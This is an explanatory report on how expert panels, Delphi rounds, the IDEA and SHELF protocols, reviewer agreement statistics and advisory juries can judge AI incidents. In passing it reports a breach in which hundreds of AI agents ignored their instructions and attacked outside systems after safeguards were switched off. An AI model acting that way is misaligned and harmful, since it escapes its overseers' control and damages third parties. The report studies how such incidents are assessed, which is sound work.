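Gomez and colleagues applied their scheme to ten other incidents and found problems with both vague and precise thresholds. The EU's phrase "serious harm to a person's health" depends on a measure of seriousness that developers don't have. California's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion are easy to apply, but a cyber breach that caused documented psychological harm to 10,000 users would fall below both. Because a question can pass the clairvoyance test and still miss what people care about, organisers should ask about several definitions side by side. They can also ask for a forecast, such as whether a California court or agency will rule by the end of 2028 that the breach was a critical safety incident.

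### Delphi: anonymous rounds with feedback

Once the questions are fixed, the organiser needs to collect answers without letting the most senior or most talkative member determine them. In the Delphi method, which researchers at the American think tank RAND developed in the 1950s, each member answers alone and usually gives reasons. The organiser sends everyone an anonymous summary, members revise their answers if they wish, and the cycle repeats for two or more rounds. The result is usually a middle answer, a measure of how far the answers spread, and a record of the members' arguments.

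In an early Delphi experiment, which Dalkey and Helmer published in 1963, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs Soviet planners would need to cut American munitions output by a set amount. Over five rounds, the ratio of the highest answer to the lowest fell from about 100 to about 2. Nobody ever learned the right number, so the experiment shows that the method can produce agreement but not that the agreement was accurate.

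Questions with known answers give better evidence. *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed experiments that compared Delphi with simpler methods. In twelve studies, Delphi was more accurate than averaging the answers of people who never interacted; it was less accurate in two and equally accurate in two. Compared with ordinary meetings, it was more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one and equally accurate in two. Many of these experiments used students answering almanac questions, so they are only a rough guide to how specialists would judge an incident record.

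*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent Delphi on AI risk. The study recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of them finished all three. In the second and third rounds, the experts saw histograms of the previous answers and other members' anonymised reasons. The study covered 24 broad types of risk rather than a particular incident, but an incident panel would face most of the same choices.

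The experts used a five-point scale to rate how vulnerable different groups were to each risk and how responsible each group was for dealing with it. Saeri and colleagues declared consensus when at least 90% of answers lay within one point of the median and more than 60% lay exactly on it. Their chart captions include only the first condition, which is much easier to meet. With a median of 3, for instance, answers of 2, 3 and 4 all count towards the 90%.

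The experts agreed most at the extremes. They reached consensus on 81% of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable" but only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". Some of this gap may be arithmetic. If the median is 5 on a scale that stops at 5, at least half the answers must be 5, so the 60% condition is nearly met before any discussion. With a median of 3, far fewer than half the answers may be 3.

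For severity, Saeri and colleagues used a better format, in which each expert spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Suppose one expert puts all 100 points on "substantial" while another puts 50 on "negligible" and 50 on "catastrophic". Both average 3 out of 5, but the second is far more worried about catastrophe, which a single rating would hide. Saeri and colleagues applied no consensus rule to these distributions, and reported that experts differed sharply on how many points to put on catastrophe.

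On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if organisations and governments added no new AI-specific precautions. For dangerous AI capabilities, the average was 21.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. That interval describes uncertainty about the panel's average, and individual opinions ranged more widely. Saeri and colleagues caution that the figures summarise the experts' beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

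The clairvoyant would also have had trouble with parts of the questionnaire. "Severe" financial loss stopped at $10 billion and "catastrophic" began at $100 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fell into neither level. A second scenario assumed "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have pictured different policies. The question on the welfare of AI systems was the least successful. The harm scale did not cover harm to AI systems, experts read the question in different ways, and the researchers left the results out of their main charts.

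The ranking also changed with the question. Overreliance on AI came 20th by severity but eighth when experts picked the three risks that most concerned them. The groups answering also differed, because experts rated severity only for risks they knew about but could choose their top concerns from the whole list. An organiser who asked only one of these questions would not have seen how much the ranking could change.

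The article reports the final ratings but not how much they changed between rounds. This is a serious omission in a Delphi study, because readers need those changes to distinguish the effect of feedback from opinions the experts already held. Even with that data, unchanged ratings would be hard to interpret. The survey filled in each expert's earlier answers automatically, so an expert who had stopped thinking about a question looked the same as one who had reconsidered and kept their answer. In addition, 58 people left before the end. If dissenters are more likely to leave, the remaining panel will look more united even if nobody has changed their mind.

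Another weakness of Delphi for incident review is that members cannot question each other directly, so a misreading of a log entry can persist for several rounds unless the organiser notices it and passes on a correction.

### IDEA: estimate, talk, estimate again

Researchers at the University of Melbourne developed the IDEA protocol, which adds discussion to Delphi. The name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Members first study the evidence and give private estimates. They then see everyone's anonymised answers and discuss them with a facilitator, who asks what evidence supports the high and low estimates and whether members understood the question the same way. Each member then makes a second private estimate, without having to agree with the others, and the organiser combines these estimates, usually by averaging.

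For a quantity, IDEA uses four steps. Suppose the panel wants to know what share of the 700 attacking agents had been given an impossible task, which bears on how far the test's design caused the attack. Each member answers:

1. Realistically, what is the lowest the share could be?
2. Realistically, what is the highest?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true share lies between your lowest and highest figures?

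Thinking about the extremes first discourages members from fixing on a favourite number and adding a narrow margin around it. In the fourth step, members state their confidence in the range they have already chosen, which people find easier than producing a range to match a confidence level the organiser picked.

Members will state different levels of confidence, so the organiser has to rescale their ranges before comparing them. If *B* is the best guess, *L* and *H* the lowest and highest values, *C* the stated confidence and *S* the level the organiser wants, the new limits are

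lower limit = *B* − (*B* − *L*) × *S*/*C*

upper limit = *B* + (*H* − *B*) × *S*/*C*

If a member gives a lowest estimate of 35%, a highest of 85% and a best of 65%, with 60% confidence in the range, the formula converts these answers to an 80% range of 25% to about 92%. The formula assumes for convenience that ranges widen in proportion to confidence, though people don't necessarily think this way. It can also produce impossible limits, such as a share above 100%, which the organiser then replaces with the nearest possible value.

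Speirs-Bridge and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, tested the four steps on epidemiologists, public health experts and ecologists. After rescaling, ranges that should have contained the truth 80% of the time did so about 68% of the time. The experts were still overconfident, but less so than in most earlier research, where experts gave ranges for a fixed level of confidence.

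*Eliciting Improved Quantitative Judgements Using the IDEA Protocol* (Hemming et al., 2018) gave the whole protocol a fair test outside the laboratory. Seventy-six people in eight groups predicted 14 measurements on the Great Barrier Reef before the results were available. Pooled judgements almost always beat those of individuals, and discussion followed by a second estimate improved both. The researchers credited part of the gain to clearing up ambiguous wording, which suggests that even careful question writers should expect panel members to find problems the writers missed.

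Yes-or-no questions need only the first three steps. A member might say that the chance of an adverse court ruling is at least 20%, at most 60% and most likely 35%. No later event can show whether the range was right, because a court either rules against the company or does not. The range is still useful because giving it makes the member think of reasons on both sides, and the organiser can see from it how easily new evidence might change her estimate.

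IDEA fails when members don't take part in the discussion, which often happens when the discussion runs online over several days. Averaging can also hide disagreement. If half the panel thinks 10% of the agents had impossible tasks and the other half thinks 90%, the average is 50%, which nobody believes, so the organiser should publish the individual estimates too.

### The Sheffield framework: one distribution from the whole group

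In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), the organisers ask the group to settle on a single answer. The statisticians Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed it for decision-makers who need one probability distribution to put into a model. In its 2014 guidance on expert judgement, the European Food Safety Authority recommended SHELF, Delphi, and a method that weights experts by their accuracy on seed questions, whose answers the organisers know.

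A SHELF panel is small and meets with a trained facilitator, often for a day or more. The members first agree on a written summary of the evidence. Each then privately estimates the quantity by giving a plausible range, a median and two quartiles. The true value is equally likely to be above or below the median, and the quartiles cut each half into two equally likely parts. For the share of agents with impossible tasks, a member might give a range of 20% to 95%, a median of 60%, and quartiles of 45% and 72%. This means she thinks the answer is equally likely to fall in 20–45%, 45–60%, 60–72% or 72–95%. If she would rather bet on one of these intervals than another, she has to adjust her figures.

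The facilitator fits a curve to each member's figures and shows all the curves together. After discussing the differences, the members agree on what a "rational impartial observer" would believe after seeing the individual judgements and hearing the debate. Framing the question this way lets a member accept the group's curve without giving up her own opinion. The facilitator then shows the group what the fitted curve implies, such as a 5% chance that the share is below 30%, and the members revise the curve until they accept its implications. The output is one distribution and a written record of how the group reached it.

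Much of SHELF's success depends on the facilitator, who has to stop a confident member from deciding alone what the imaginary observer would believe. A single curve can also make a divided panel look united. This matters more when the public wants to know whether experts disagree about an incident than when an engineer needs an input for a calculation. SHELF therefore suits the technical quantities within a dispute better than its central questions. It is also less useful for yes-or-no questions, because the answer is a single probability and not a curve.

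### What discussion does to a group

The three procedures differ mainly in how much they let members talk. Experiments support talking when someone can demonstrate the right answer. In *Collaborative Reasoning* (Moshman and Geil, 1998), only 9% of students working alone solved a logic puzzle, compared with 75% of groups of five or six. Once one member saw the solution, the others could follow the reasoning. Some questions about an incident also have answers that one member can demonstrate. If the panel is unsure whether an alert fired before or after agents reached the internet, a member who can read the logs may settle it in minutes.

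Discussion can help with rough estimates too. In *Aggregated Knowledge from a Small Number of Debates Outperforms the Wisdom of Large Crowds* (Navajas et al., 2018), more than 5,000 people at a public event privately answered general knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Groups of five then discussed some of the questions and agreed on answers. The average of just four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of all the private ones. Because the groups worked separately, an error in one did not spread to the rest, a protection that a single panel in one room lacks.

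Groups are much worse at bringing out what only one member knows than what everyone knows. In "hidden profile" experiments, researchers give some facts to everyone and others to single members, so the group must pool them to find the best answer. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 such studies. Groups spent most of their time on facts that everyone already had, and were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had the full information. An AI incident panel that mixes security engineers, lawyers and alignment researchers is at risk of the same problem. A facilitator can reduce it by asking each specialist for facts the others are unlikely to know.

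Seeing other people's numbers can make a group's estimates more alike without making them more accurate, even if members never talk. Lorenz and colleagues (2011), in *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, asked 144 students to answer factual questions five times each. Those who saw others' answers moved closer together and became more confident, but their collective error did not shrink. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, found that feedback improved a group's average when everyone had equal influence, because people with accurate answers revised them less. The benefit became unreliable when one person was far better connected than the rest. Delphi is designed to give members equal influence, unlike a meeting with a famous chair.

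Discussion among people who already lean the same way tends to push them further in that direction. *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) reports an experiment in which about sixty residents of two Colorado cities, one liberal and one conservative, discussed climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in small groups with others from their own city. The liberals became more liberal and the conservatives more conservative, even in their anonymous answers afterwards. The views of a panel mostly of people who already fear loss of control, or mostly of people who think the fear is marketing, could well shift in the same way.

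The most relevant experiment for judging seriousness used mock juries. In *Deliberating About Dollars*, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000) recruited more than 3,000 people eligible for jury service and formed more than 500 six-person juries. The jurors considered personal injury cases in which they could award punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant. Each juror wrote down a private judgement before the jury tried to agree on a verdict. The agreed awards were systematically higher than the median of the jurors' private figures. In 27% of the juries, the award was at least as high as the highest private figure.

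The researchers attributed this to jurors who want to punish a company finding it easier to argue for more money than their opponents do to argue for less. When jurors rated the punishment on a scale instead of in dollars, deliberation raised high ratings and lowered low ones. Deliberation also made dollar awards less predictable, so two juries hearing the same case were likely to differ more than the difference between two randomly chosen jurors might suggest.

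The experiment shows that an agreed verdict may be a poor summary of what members thought before they deliberated. It cannot show that the higher awards were wrong, because punitive damages have no correct amount. A panel that had to agree on a penalty for OpenAI could settle on a figure above nearly all its members' starting figures, and a reader could not tell this from the verdict alone.

The main reason to collect private estimates first is to preserve information that members might otherwise drop when they hear a confident colleague. The estimates also give the organiser a baseline for measuring the effect of discussion. *Knowing Others' Preferences Degrades the Quality of Group Decisions* (Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 2010) reports that people who learned at the outset which option the others preferred paid less attention to the evidence that followed. An organiser could therefore have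 members exchange facts and reasons before showing them each other's numbers, although both Delphi and IDEA normally present the two together.

A private second estimate removes the pressure to reach unanimity, but the discussion can still influence it, as the anonymous answers in Colorado showed. If the panel's median for "this was a grave incident" moves from 55% to 80% during a discussion, the organiser should publish both figures and say what new evidence, if any, came up.

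## How far reviewers agree on the same record

Before trusting a panel's combined answer, an organiser needs to know how much its members would differ if each judged the same record alone. If they would differ a lot, the combined answer depends heavily on who joined the panel.

### Doctors reviewing doctors

Doctors have judged one another's cases for decades. In *The Reliability of Peer Assessments of Quality of Care*, Goldman (1992) reviewed the published studies and concluded that doctors agree about the quality of a colleague's care only slightly more often than they would by chance.

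Hayward and Hofer (2001), in *Estimating Hospital Deaths Due to Medical Errors*, asked whether better conduct would have prevented the harm, which is close to the question an AI incident panel has to answer. Fourteen trained doctors used a structured form to make 383 reviews of 111 deaths at seven American veterans' hospitals. They rated almost a quarter of the deaths as at least possibly preventable, and 6% as probably or definitely preventable. Reliability was only 0.34 for two reviewers. When one reviewer rated a death as probably or definitely preventable, another reviewer was about as likely to rate it as definitely not preventable as to agree.

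This disagreement can inflate a count of errors. Most ratings were near zero, so a few reviewers who saw a fatal mistake where others saw none could raise the average a lot. After allowing for this and for how ill the patients already were, Hayward and Hofer estimated that the best care would have given only 0.5% of the patients at least three more months of life in good mental condition. A count of "preventable" AI incidents that relied on one reviewer per incident could be inflated in the same way.

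Agreement also varies widely within one profession. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) note in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* that when psychiatrists tested the current American manual of mental disorders, kappa (agreement corrected for chance) ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis. The psychiatrists had the same training and used the same manual for every diagnosis, so the variation came largely from the condition they were asked to diagnose.

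### Classifying AI incidents

The most direct test on AI incidents is a small pilot described in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research separately read the raw reports on ten incidents from a public database and sorted each incident under five schemes, using no outside information. For severity, each reviewer gave every incident ten ratings, one for each type of harm. Weighted kappa, which treats 2 against 3 as a smaller disagreement than 1 against 4, was 0.31 for severity and 0.56 for the incident's risk level under the EU's AI Act. MIT attributes the disagreement to differences in experience, incomplete reports and schemes that call for judgement. The 0.56 is a rough figure because, with ten incidents, reclassifying one changes raw agreement on the EU levels by ten percentage points.

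The two reviewers then discussed their differences and agreed on a single set of labels, which the MIT team used to grade eight language models. Several models matched or beat the human baseline on severity, cause and broad type of risk. But the comparison favours the models, because the baseline measures how well one reviewer's first answers matched the other's, mistakes included, while the models were graded against labels both reviewers had checked. A model no better than either reviewer could therefore score above the baseline.

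The models did worst on the EU risk levels, where four of the eight agreed with the consensus less than chance would predict. The team had Claude Opus 4.6 study the models' reasoning and propose five clarifications to the instructions. With these clarifications, Opus 4.6 reached the human baseline on all five schemes. But the team developed and tested them on the same ten incidents, so nobody yet knows whether they help with other incidents.

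Engineers at Microsoft agreed far more closely on a narrower question. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, sorted 156 serious failures of a service that runs AI models by root cause into four groups: infrastructure, model configuration, the software that runs the model, and operations. Two people tried a draft rulebook on about a fifth of the incidents, reconciled their answers and refined the rules. Five engineers then labelled about 31 incidents each. When the team relabelled a sample of 31 incidents, kappa between the old and new labels was 0.89, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.75 to 1.00. This kappa depends on very few mismatches. If the sample had roughly the same mix of causes as the full set, 29 matching labels would give about 0.89 and 28 about 0.83.

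The rulebook explains much of the result because it lists concrete faults under each cause, such as memory leaks, bad nodes and invalid weights, which an engineer can look for in logs and post-mortem reports. MIT's reviewers, by contrast, had to judge how bad a harm was from whatever details were in the reports.

But a rule can also produce agreement without making the answer any better. Many failures have several causes, and the engineers' rule was to choose the one that appeared first in the incident summary. Under that rule, every reviewer would label the Hugging Face breach misalignment if the summary opened with agents ignoring their instructions, or a security failure if it opened with OpenAI's failure to enforce those instructions. Kappa would be perfect in both cases, but the label would depend on which cause the summary's writer put first.

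Rules can help reviewers agree even on questions about proper conduct. In *BARC-Bench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents take unsafe actions while carrying out harmless-looking requests, three people checked 300 attempts by two models. Each task came with a rubric describing the actions that would be unsafe in that setting. Pairs of reviewers agreed 93.3% of the time on average.

That figure probably overstates how much the reviewers would agree unaided. They saw an AI judge's verdict on each attempt, which may have drawn them towards the same answer. The figure is also not corrected for chance agreement, which would be high if unsafe attempts were rare.

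### Judging what matters most

Specialists agree less when they have to judge what is important. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer, which first required checking whether the researchers agreed with each other. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, with four researchers assigned to each group of three proposals. Before any discussion, two researchers comparing the same pair of proposals preferred the same one 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

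The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each revised preference with those of the two researchers in the other pair, who had held a separate discussion. Overall, agreement fell from 53% to 49%, so talking did not generally lead people to a view that others had reached independently. Agreement rose from 59% to 68% when the researcher whose preference they were checking reported strong confidence, but this covered fewer than a fifth of the comparisons.

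The finished test therefore keeps only clear cases, 92 pairs of proposals in which a highly confident researcher scored one proposal at least two points above the other on a five-point scale. Other researchers agreed with these choices an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model in August, agreed 60% of the time at its highest effort setting, narrowly better than chance, and 48% at its lowest. No other model did clearly better than chance.

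A model that guessed on 92 pairs could easily score anywhere from 40% to 60%, so the test can't rank models that score in this range. A low score doesn't prove bad judgement either, since the "right" answer is one researcher's preference and nobody carried out the proposals to see which was better. But a low score is still a reason against using a current model in place of expert reviewers on such questions.

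The security organisation OWASP publishes a list of the ten most important risks in software built on language models, which draws on a survey of about 29 practitioners. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, project leads Lambros and Wilson (2026) compared the experts' ranking with 6,639 labelled incidents, rather than comparing the experts with each other. For the 17 risks they could measure, weighted kappa was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57. Because the interval includes zero, the experts' ranking and the incident-based ranking may agree no better than chance.

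The experts ranked importance, while the incident data measured how often each problem reached public databases, so the difference between the two rankings doesn't show that the experts were wrong. Prompt injection (smuggling instructions into text that a model reads) came first in the experts' ranking but 12th in the incident data. Lambros and Wilson suggest that developers already defend against it heavily, so fewer successful attacks become public. Misinformation came 13th in the experts' ranking and second in the data, partly because its definition is so broad. A deepfake video that spreads political lies fits three of the categories, and the human checkers also found it hard to choose between them.

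### How many reviewers a panel needs

A panel can still give a stable answer when its members agree poorly, because averaging cancels some of their errors. Suppose each rating is the case's true value plus an error, and the reviewers' errors are unrelated. Let *T* be the variance of the true values and *E* the variance of the errors. The reliability of one reviewer is *r* = *T*/(*T* + *E*). Averaging *k* reviewers divides the error variance by *k*, so the reliability of their average is

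*R* = *T*/(*T* + *E*/*k*) = *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

This is the Spearman-Brown formula, named after two psychologists who published it separately in 1910.

The study by Jafari and colleagues provides a worked case. Three psychiatrists each rated the same 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, delusions and addiction. They used eight five-point scales, including the severity of potential harm, empathy, and how clearly the reply set out the limits of what an AI can do. Before starting, they spent 90 minutes practising and discussing the scales. The intraclass correlation for a single rater, with all the scales pooled, was still only 0.269, so about 27% of the variation in the ratings came from differences between the things rated. For the average of three raters, the formula gives

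*R* = (3 × 0.269)/(1 + 2 × 0.269) = 0.525

To find how many raters a target requires, solve for *k*:

*k* = *R*(1 − *r*)/(*r*(1 − *R*))

Reaching a reliability of 0.80, a common target, takes eleven raters: (0.80 × 0.731)/(0.269 × 0.20) = 10.9. The gain from each extra rater shrinks quickly after that, and reaching 0.90 would take 25. The table applies the same calculation to some of the separate scales.

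| What the psychiatrists rated | Reliability of one rater | Reliability of the average of three | Raters needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity about the AI's limits | 0.087 | 0.223 | 42 |
| Severity of potential harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | 18 |
| All eight scales pooled | 0.269 | 0.525 | 11 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 10 |

MIT's weighted kappa behaves much like an intraclass correlation, so the same arithmetic suggests that its severity ratings need about nine reviewers. The kappa of 0.31 comes from only two reviewers, so this estimate is only a guide for planning.

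The calculation depends on reviewers' errors being unrelated. Eleven reviewers who rely on the same mistaken summary will agree and all be wrong. Eleven runs of one language model don't amount to eleven independent reviewers either. In MIT's pilot, Opus 4.6 answered consistently 94% of the time when the team repeated a task, but a model can repeat a mistake as consistently as a correct answer.

### When reviewers differ on principle

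The formula treats every disagreement as noise, meaning error that would change if other reviewers did the work or the same reviewers repeated it. Some of the psychiatrists' disagreement was clearly not noise. The strictest psychiatrist, whom the study calls Expert C, gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 out of 5 for clarity about the AI's limits. Of the 170 replies that Expert A gave a 4, Expert C gave 163 a 2.

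Interviews explained the pattern. Expert C gave high marks only if the reply reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional, because the AI could not know how isolated they were or who they could turn to. Expert A was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. Both understood the scale but disagreed about what a chatbot owes a vulnerable person, so more practice with the scale might not have changed either view.

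Averaging their 4 and 2 gives 3, a mark that matches neither standard. If half the members of a much larger panel shared A's standard and half shared C's, the average for these replies would settle near 3. A second panel recruited in the same way would get almost the same result, so the average would be reliable, as the formula indicates. But if three-quarters of the members shared C's standard, the average for the same replies would settle near 2.5. The average would be measuring the mix of opinions on the panel, and reporting it alone would hide the dispute.

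An organiser could correct for a harsh reviewer by adding the average gap between that reviewer's marks and the others' to each of the reviewer's marks, provided the reviewer ranks the cases in much the same order as everyone else. This would achieve little here, because C gave nearly every reply the same mark and so hardly ranked them.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement in their study was principled and not the result of measurement error. Their case is strong on the AI's limits but weaker elsewhere. Each psychiatrist rated each reply only once, so nobody knows how often they would have contradicted themselves. They also stress that disagreement was greatest on the most serious topics, but the difference was modest. Ratings were on average 0.60 points from the panel's mean for replies about suicide and 0.46 points for replies about attention deficit disorder.

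The study's interpretation of Expert C's harm ratings is also doubtful. It describes 5 as the best mark on every scale, yet treats C's high harm marks as a sign that C saw more danger. If 5 meant little harm, C was the least worried of the three experts.

Baig and colleagues recorded the safety researchers' discussions and used a language model to sort the causes of disagreement. The results give a rough idea of how noise and differences of principle can mix. In 37% of cases, someone had misread the proposal, the text or its relation to the prompt was unclear, or someone did not know about earlier work. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new settings. In 21%, the researchers weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently, and the remaining 19% had other causes.

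A panel on the Hugging Face breach would probably face all of these. Members can correct a misread log entry once someone points it out. They can sensibly average their probabilities that the agents would have attacked an outside system even if every task had been solvable, because an experiment could in principle show who was closer. Averaging is much less useful for judging whether OpenAI was reckless to switch off its safeguards during the test, if members apply different standards of care. A panel of 40, the size of the UN's, would reach a reliability of 0.94 even if its members agreed no better than the psychiatrists. Tucker and colleagues could still reject its answer, because they disagree with the UN panel about which failure should come first.

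Before combining ratings, organisers can look for principled disagreement by giving reviewers some of the same cases again a few weeks later. A reviewer whose answers change at random is adding noise, while one who is consistently stricter than a colleague probably holds a different standard. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their approach before rating, then reporting the ratings by approach instead of as one score. They are wary of long discussions to reach consensus because experts may conform to one another.

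As with the narrower questions about misalignment, it helps to ask about facts separately from labels. Experts A and C would almost certainly have agreed on whether a reply told the user that it came from an AI, even though they disagreed on whether leaving this out was acceptable.

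## Advisory juries, mock juries and lawyers as forecasters of verdicts

A panel that forecasts a court's ruling can at least find out whether it was right. American courts began using lay panels to preview verdicts more than forty years ago, and lawyers forecast outcomes as part of their work, so there is some evidence on how accurate both groups are.

### A trial in half a day

Judge Thomas Lambros held the first summary jury trial in a federal court in northern Ohio on 5 March 1980. He meant it to help settle lawsuits in which the two sides expected different verdicts.

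*Summary Jury Trials in the Northern District of Ohio* (Jacoubovitch and Moore, 1982) describes how a summary jury trial works. The court calls ten potential jurors and gives the lawyers a short profile of each. Each side strikes out two, which leaves six. Each side then has an hour to present its case, and the plaintiff's lawyer may save part of that hour for a reply. No witnesses appear, but the lawyers can show exhibits and describe what witnesses would say, normally based on a deposition or sworn statement.

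The judge or magistrate briefly explains the law, and the jurors retire. The court encourages them to agree on a verdict, but they may instead hand in an anonymous list of each juror's views on liability and damages. Afterwards the lawyers discuss the result with the judge and set a timetable for settlement talks. Either side can ignore the verdict and go to a full trial, unless the parties agreed beforehand to be bound by it.

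Courts have not always told jurors that their verdict is only advisory. Posner (1986), in *Summary Jury Trial and Other Methods of Alternative Dispute Resolution*, criticised judges for leaving this out, while some lawyers thought that jurors who knew would make less effort. One Ohio juror wrote that the jury had felt just as obliged to be fair, and had probably worked faster because the verdict wasn't binding. A review panel on an AI incident always knows that its findings bind nobody, so its organisers cannot encourage effort by letting members believe otherwise.

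### Why settlements hide the accuracy

Jacoubovitch and Moore followed the 37 cases that the Ohio court assigned to the procedure between February and October 1980, of which 34 were personal injury claims. Eleven settled before the summary trial. By the end of January 1981, 17 of the other 26 had settled without a full trial, six were still in negotiation and one was waiting for a trial date. The remaining two had reached a full trial, and one of them settled partway through.

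In a larger survey, *Summary Jury Trials in State and Federal Courts*, Alfini (1989) found a similar pattern in two Florida programmes, a voluntary one in state courts and a compulsory one in a federal court.

| Programme | Advisory verdicts | Settled without a full trial | Went to full trial | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio, federal | 26 | 17 | 2 | 7 |
| Florida, state | 43 | 33 | 4 | 6 |
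| Florida, federal | 51 | 29 | 7 | 15 |

A settlement suggests that the advisory verdict was useful, but it also means there is no real verdict to check it against. The two studies give both an advisory result and a later courtroom result for only two of these 120 cases. In one, the advisory jury awarded $850 and the plaintiff won $25,000 at trial. In the other, the advisory jury found no liability, but the case settled for $9,000 while the plaintiff's lawyer was presenting it at trial. The lawyer said that a misunderstanding with the magistrate had kept the advisory jury from hearing the testimony that led to the settlement.

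These two misses are weak evidence that advisory juries are inaccurate, because a plaintiff who receives too little from an advisory jury has the most reason to insist on a real one. In the three Ohio cases that continued after lawyers rejected the advisory result, the advisory jurors had awarded the plaintiffs $850 or nothing. Cases that go to trial will therefore include a disproportionate number of advisory verdicts that were too low.

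Comparing advisory verdicts with settlements has the opposite problem, because the verdict influences the settlement. In one of Florida's federal cases, the defendant had offered $300,000 before the advisory jury found no liability. The offer then fell to $25,000, and the case settled for $60,000. Scored against that settlement, the advisory jury would look nearly right, even though its verdict had helped to lower the figure.

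Alfini also asked the lawyers for their opinion on whether a full trial would have produced the same award, though most of the cases never had one. In the state programme, 64% thought the advisory amount was about right, as did 53% in the federal one, and most of the others thought it was too low.

Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge and legal scholar, doubted that the procedure would reduce the parties' uncertainty much. Alfini lists his three reasons. A jury's main job is to decide which witnesses to believe, but an advisory jury sees only lawyers. If different juries would decide the same case differently, one jury's verdict is a poor guide to another's. And lawyers who become familiar with the procedure may hold back evidence to surprise their opponents at the real trial.

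The Florida lawyers' experience supports the first and third reasons. The lawyers Alfini interviewed in the state programme agreed that an advisory jury was no use where the facts were in real dispute. One gave the example of six witnesses to an accident who split evenly on whether the light was red or green. In the compulsory federal programme, several lawyers complained of gamesmanship, and one recalled an opponent who had an attractive colleague read out a key witness's testimony. Years later, lawyers quoted in the ABA Journal's *Summary Time Blues* still disliked showing their evidence in what might turn out to be only a rehearsal for the trial.

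Posner also argued that the data available in 1986 showed no fall in trials and no rise in settlements. Croley (2008) reported in *Summary Jury Trials in Charleston County, South Carolina* that no study published since then had shown either. The procedure faded in most places, although Charleston still used a version of it for small injury claims that would cost too much to try in full. Its decline is better evidence about whether it saved courts time than about whether the jurors forecast well.

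### Judges and juries hearing the same evidence

Ordinary trials allow a cleaner comparison, because the judge and jury hear the same witnesses. In the 1950s Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel of the University of Chicago asked judges how they would have decided 3,576 criminal cases that went to juries. If each hung jury is counted as half a conviction and half an acquittal, judge and jury agreed in 78% of cases. In 19% the jury acquitted someone the judge would have convicted, and in 3% the reverse happened.

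*Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2005) repeated the exercise with 318 trials from 2000 and 2001. Each judge wrote down a verdict before hearing the jury's, and the two matched 75% of the time.

Judges and juries both convict most defendants, so they would often agree by chance. Both figures look less impressive once corrected for this, with a kappa of about 0.43 for the older data and 0.36 for the newer.

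The judge's opinion still helps to predict the jury's. In Kalven and Zeisel's figures, juries convicted 77% of the defendants whom the judge would have convicted and 18% of those whom the judge would have acquitted. Someone who knew only the judge's view and forecast those two percentages would have a Brier score of 0.17, compared with 0.22 for someone who forecast the overall conviction rate of 67% every time. That is a modest gain, given that the judge had sat through the whole trial.

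Eisenberg and colleagues found little sign that complicated evidence or law caused judges and juries to disagree. Juries mainly wanted stronger proof than judges did before they would convict. Two panels can therefore read an incident record the same way and still reach different verdicts if one demands more certainty before assigning blame.

Agreement also varied by place, from 64% in Washington, DC, and 66% in the Bronx to 88% in Los Angeles and 89% in Maricopa County, Arizona. The courts may have sent different kinds of case to trial, so the figures don't prove that the jurors differed. Even so, a national average may be a poor estimate for a single courthouse.

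South Korea seems to offer the best evidence on advisory juries, because its criminal juries' verdicts do not bind the judge. Kim, Park and colleagues (2013), in *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases*, studied every jury trial in the system's first three years and found agreement on 91.4% of verdicts, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.77. But Korean judges know what the jury thinks before they rule. The statute, as translated by the Library of Congress (2022), has jurors discuss the sentence with the judges after a guilty verdict. Judges must also explain any departure from the jury's recommendation, according to The Blue Roof's *Jury Trial Becoming a Haven for Sex Offenders*. Some of the extra agreement is therefore probably judges deferring to juries.

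A lawsuit against OpenAI shows the same difficulty. In May 2026 a nine-member advisory jury in California took less than two hours to decide that Elon Musk had waited too long to sue the company over its change of direction. The judge agreed and dismissed the case. According to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, she added that she had always said she would accept the jury's verdict. The advisory verdict predicted her ruling only because she had chosen to follow it.

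If California's regulators read a panel's report on the Hugging Face breach before deciding, a match between the report and their decision would be equally hard to interpret. To test the panel's accuracy, an organiser would have to keep the panel's forecasts sealed until the regulators had decided, so the regulators could not use its advice.

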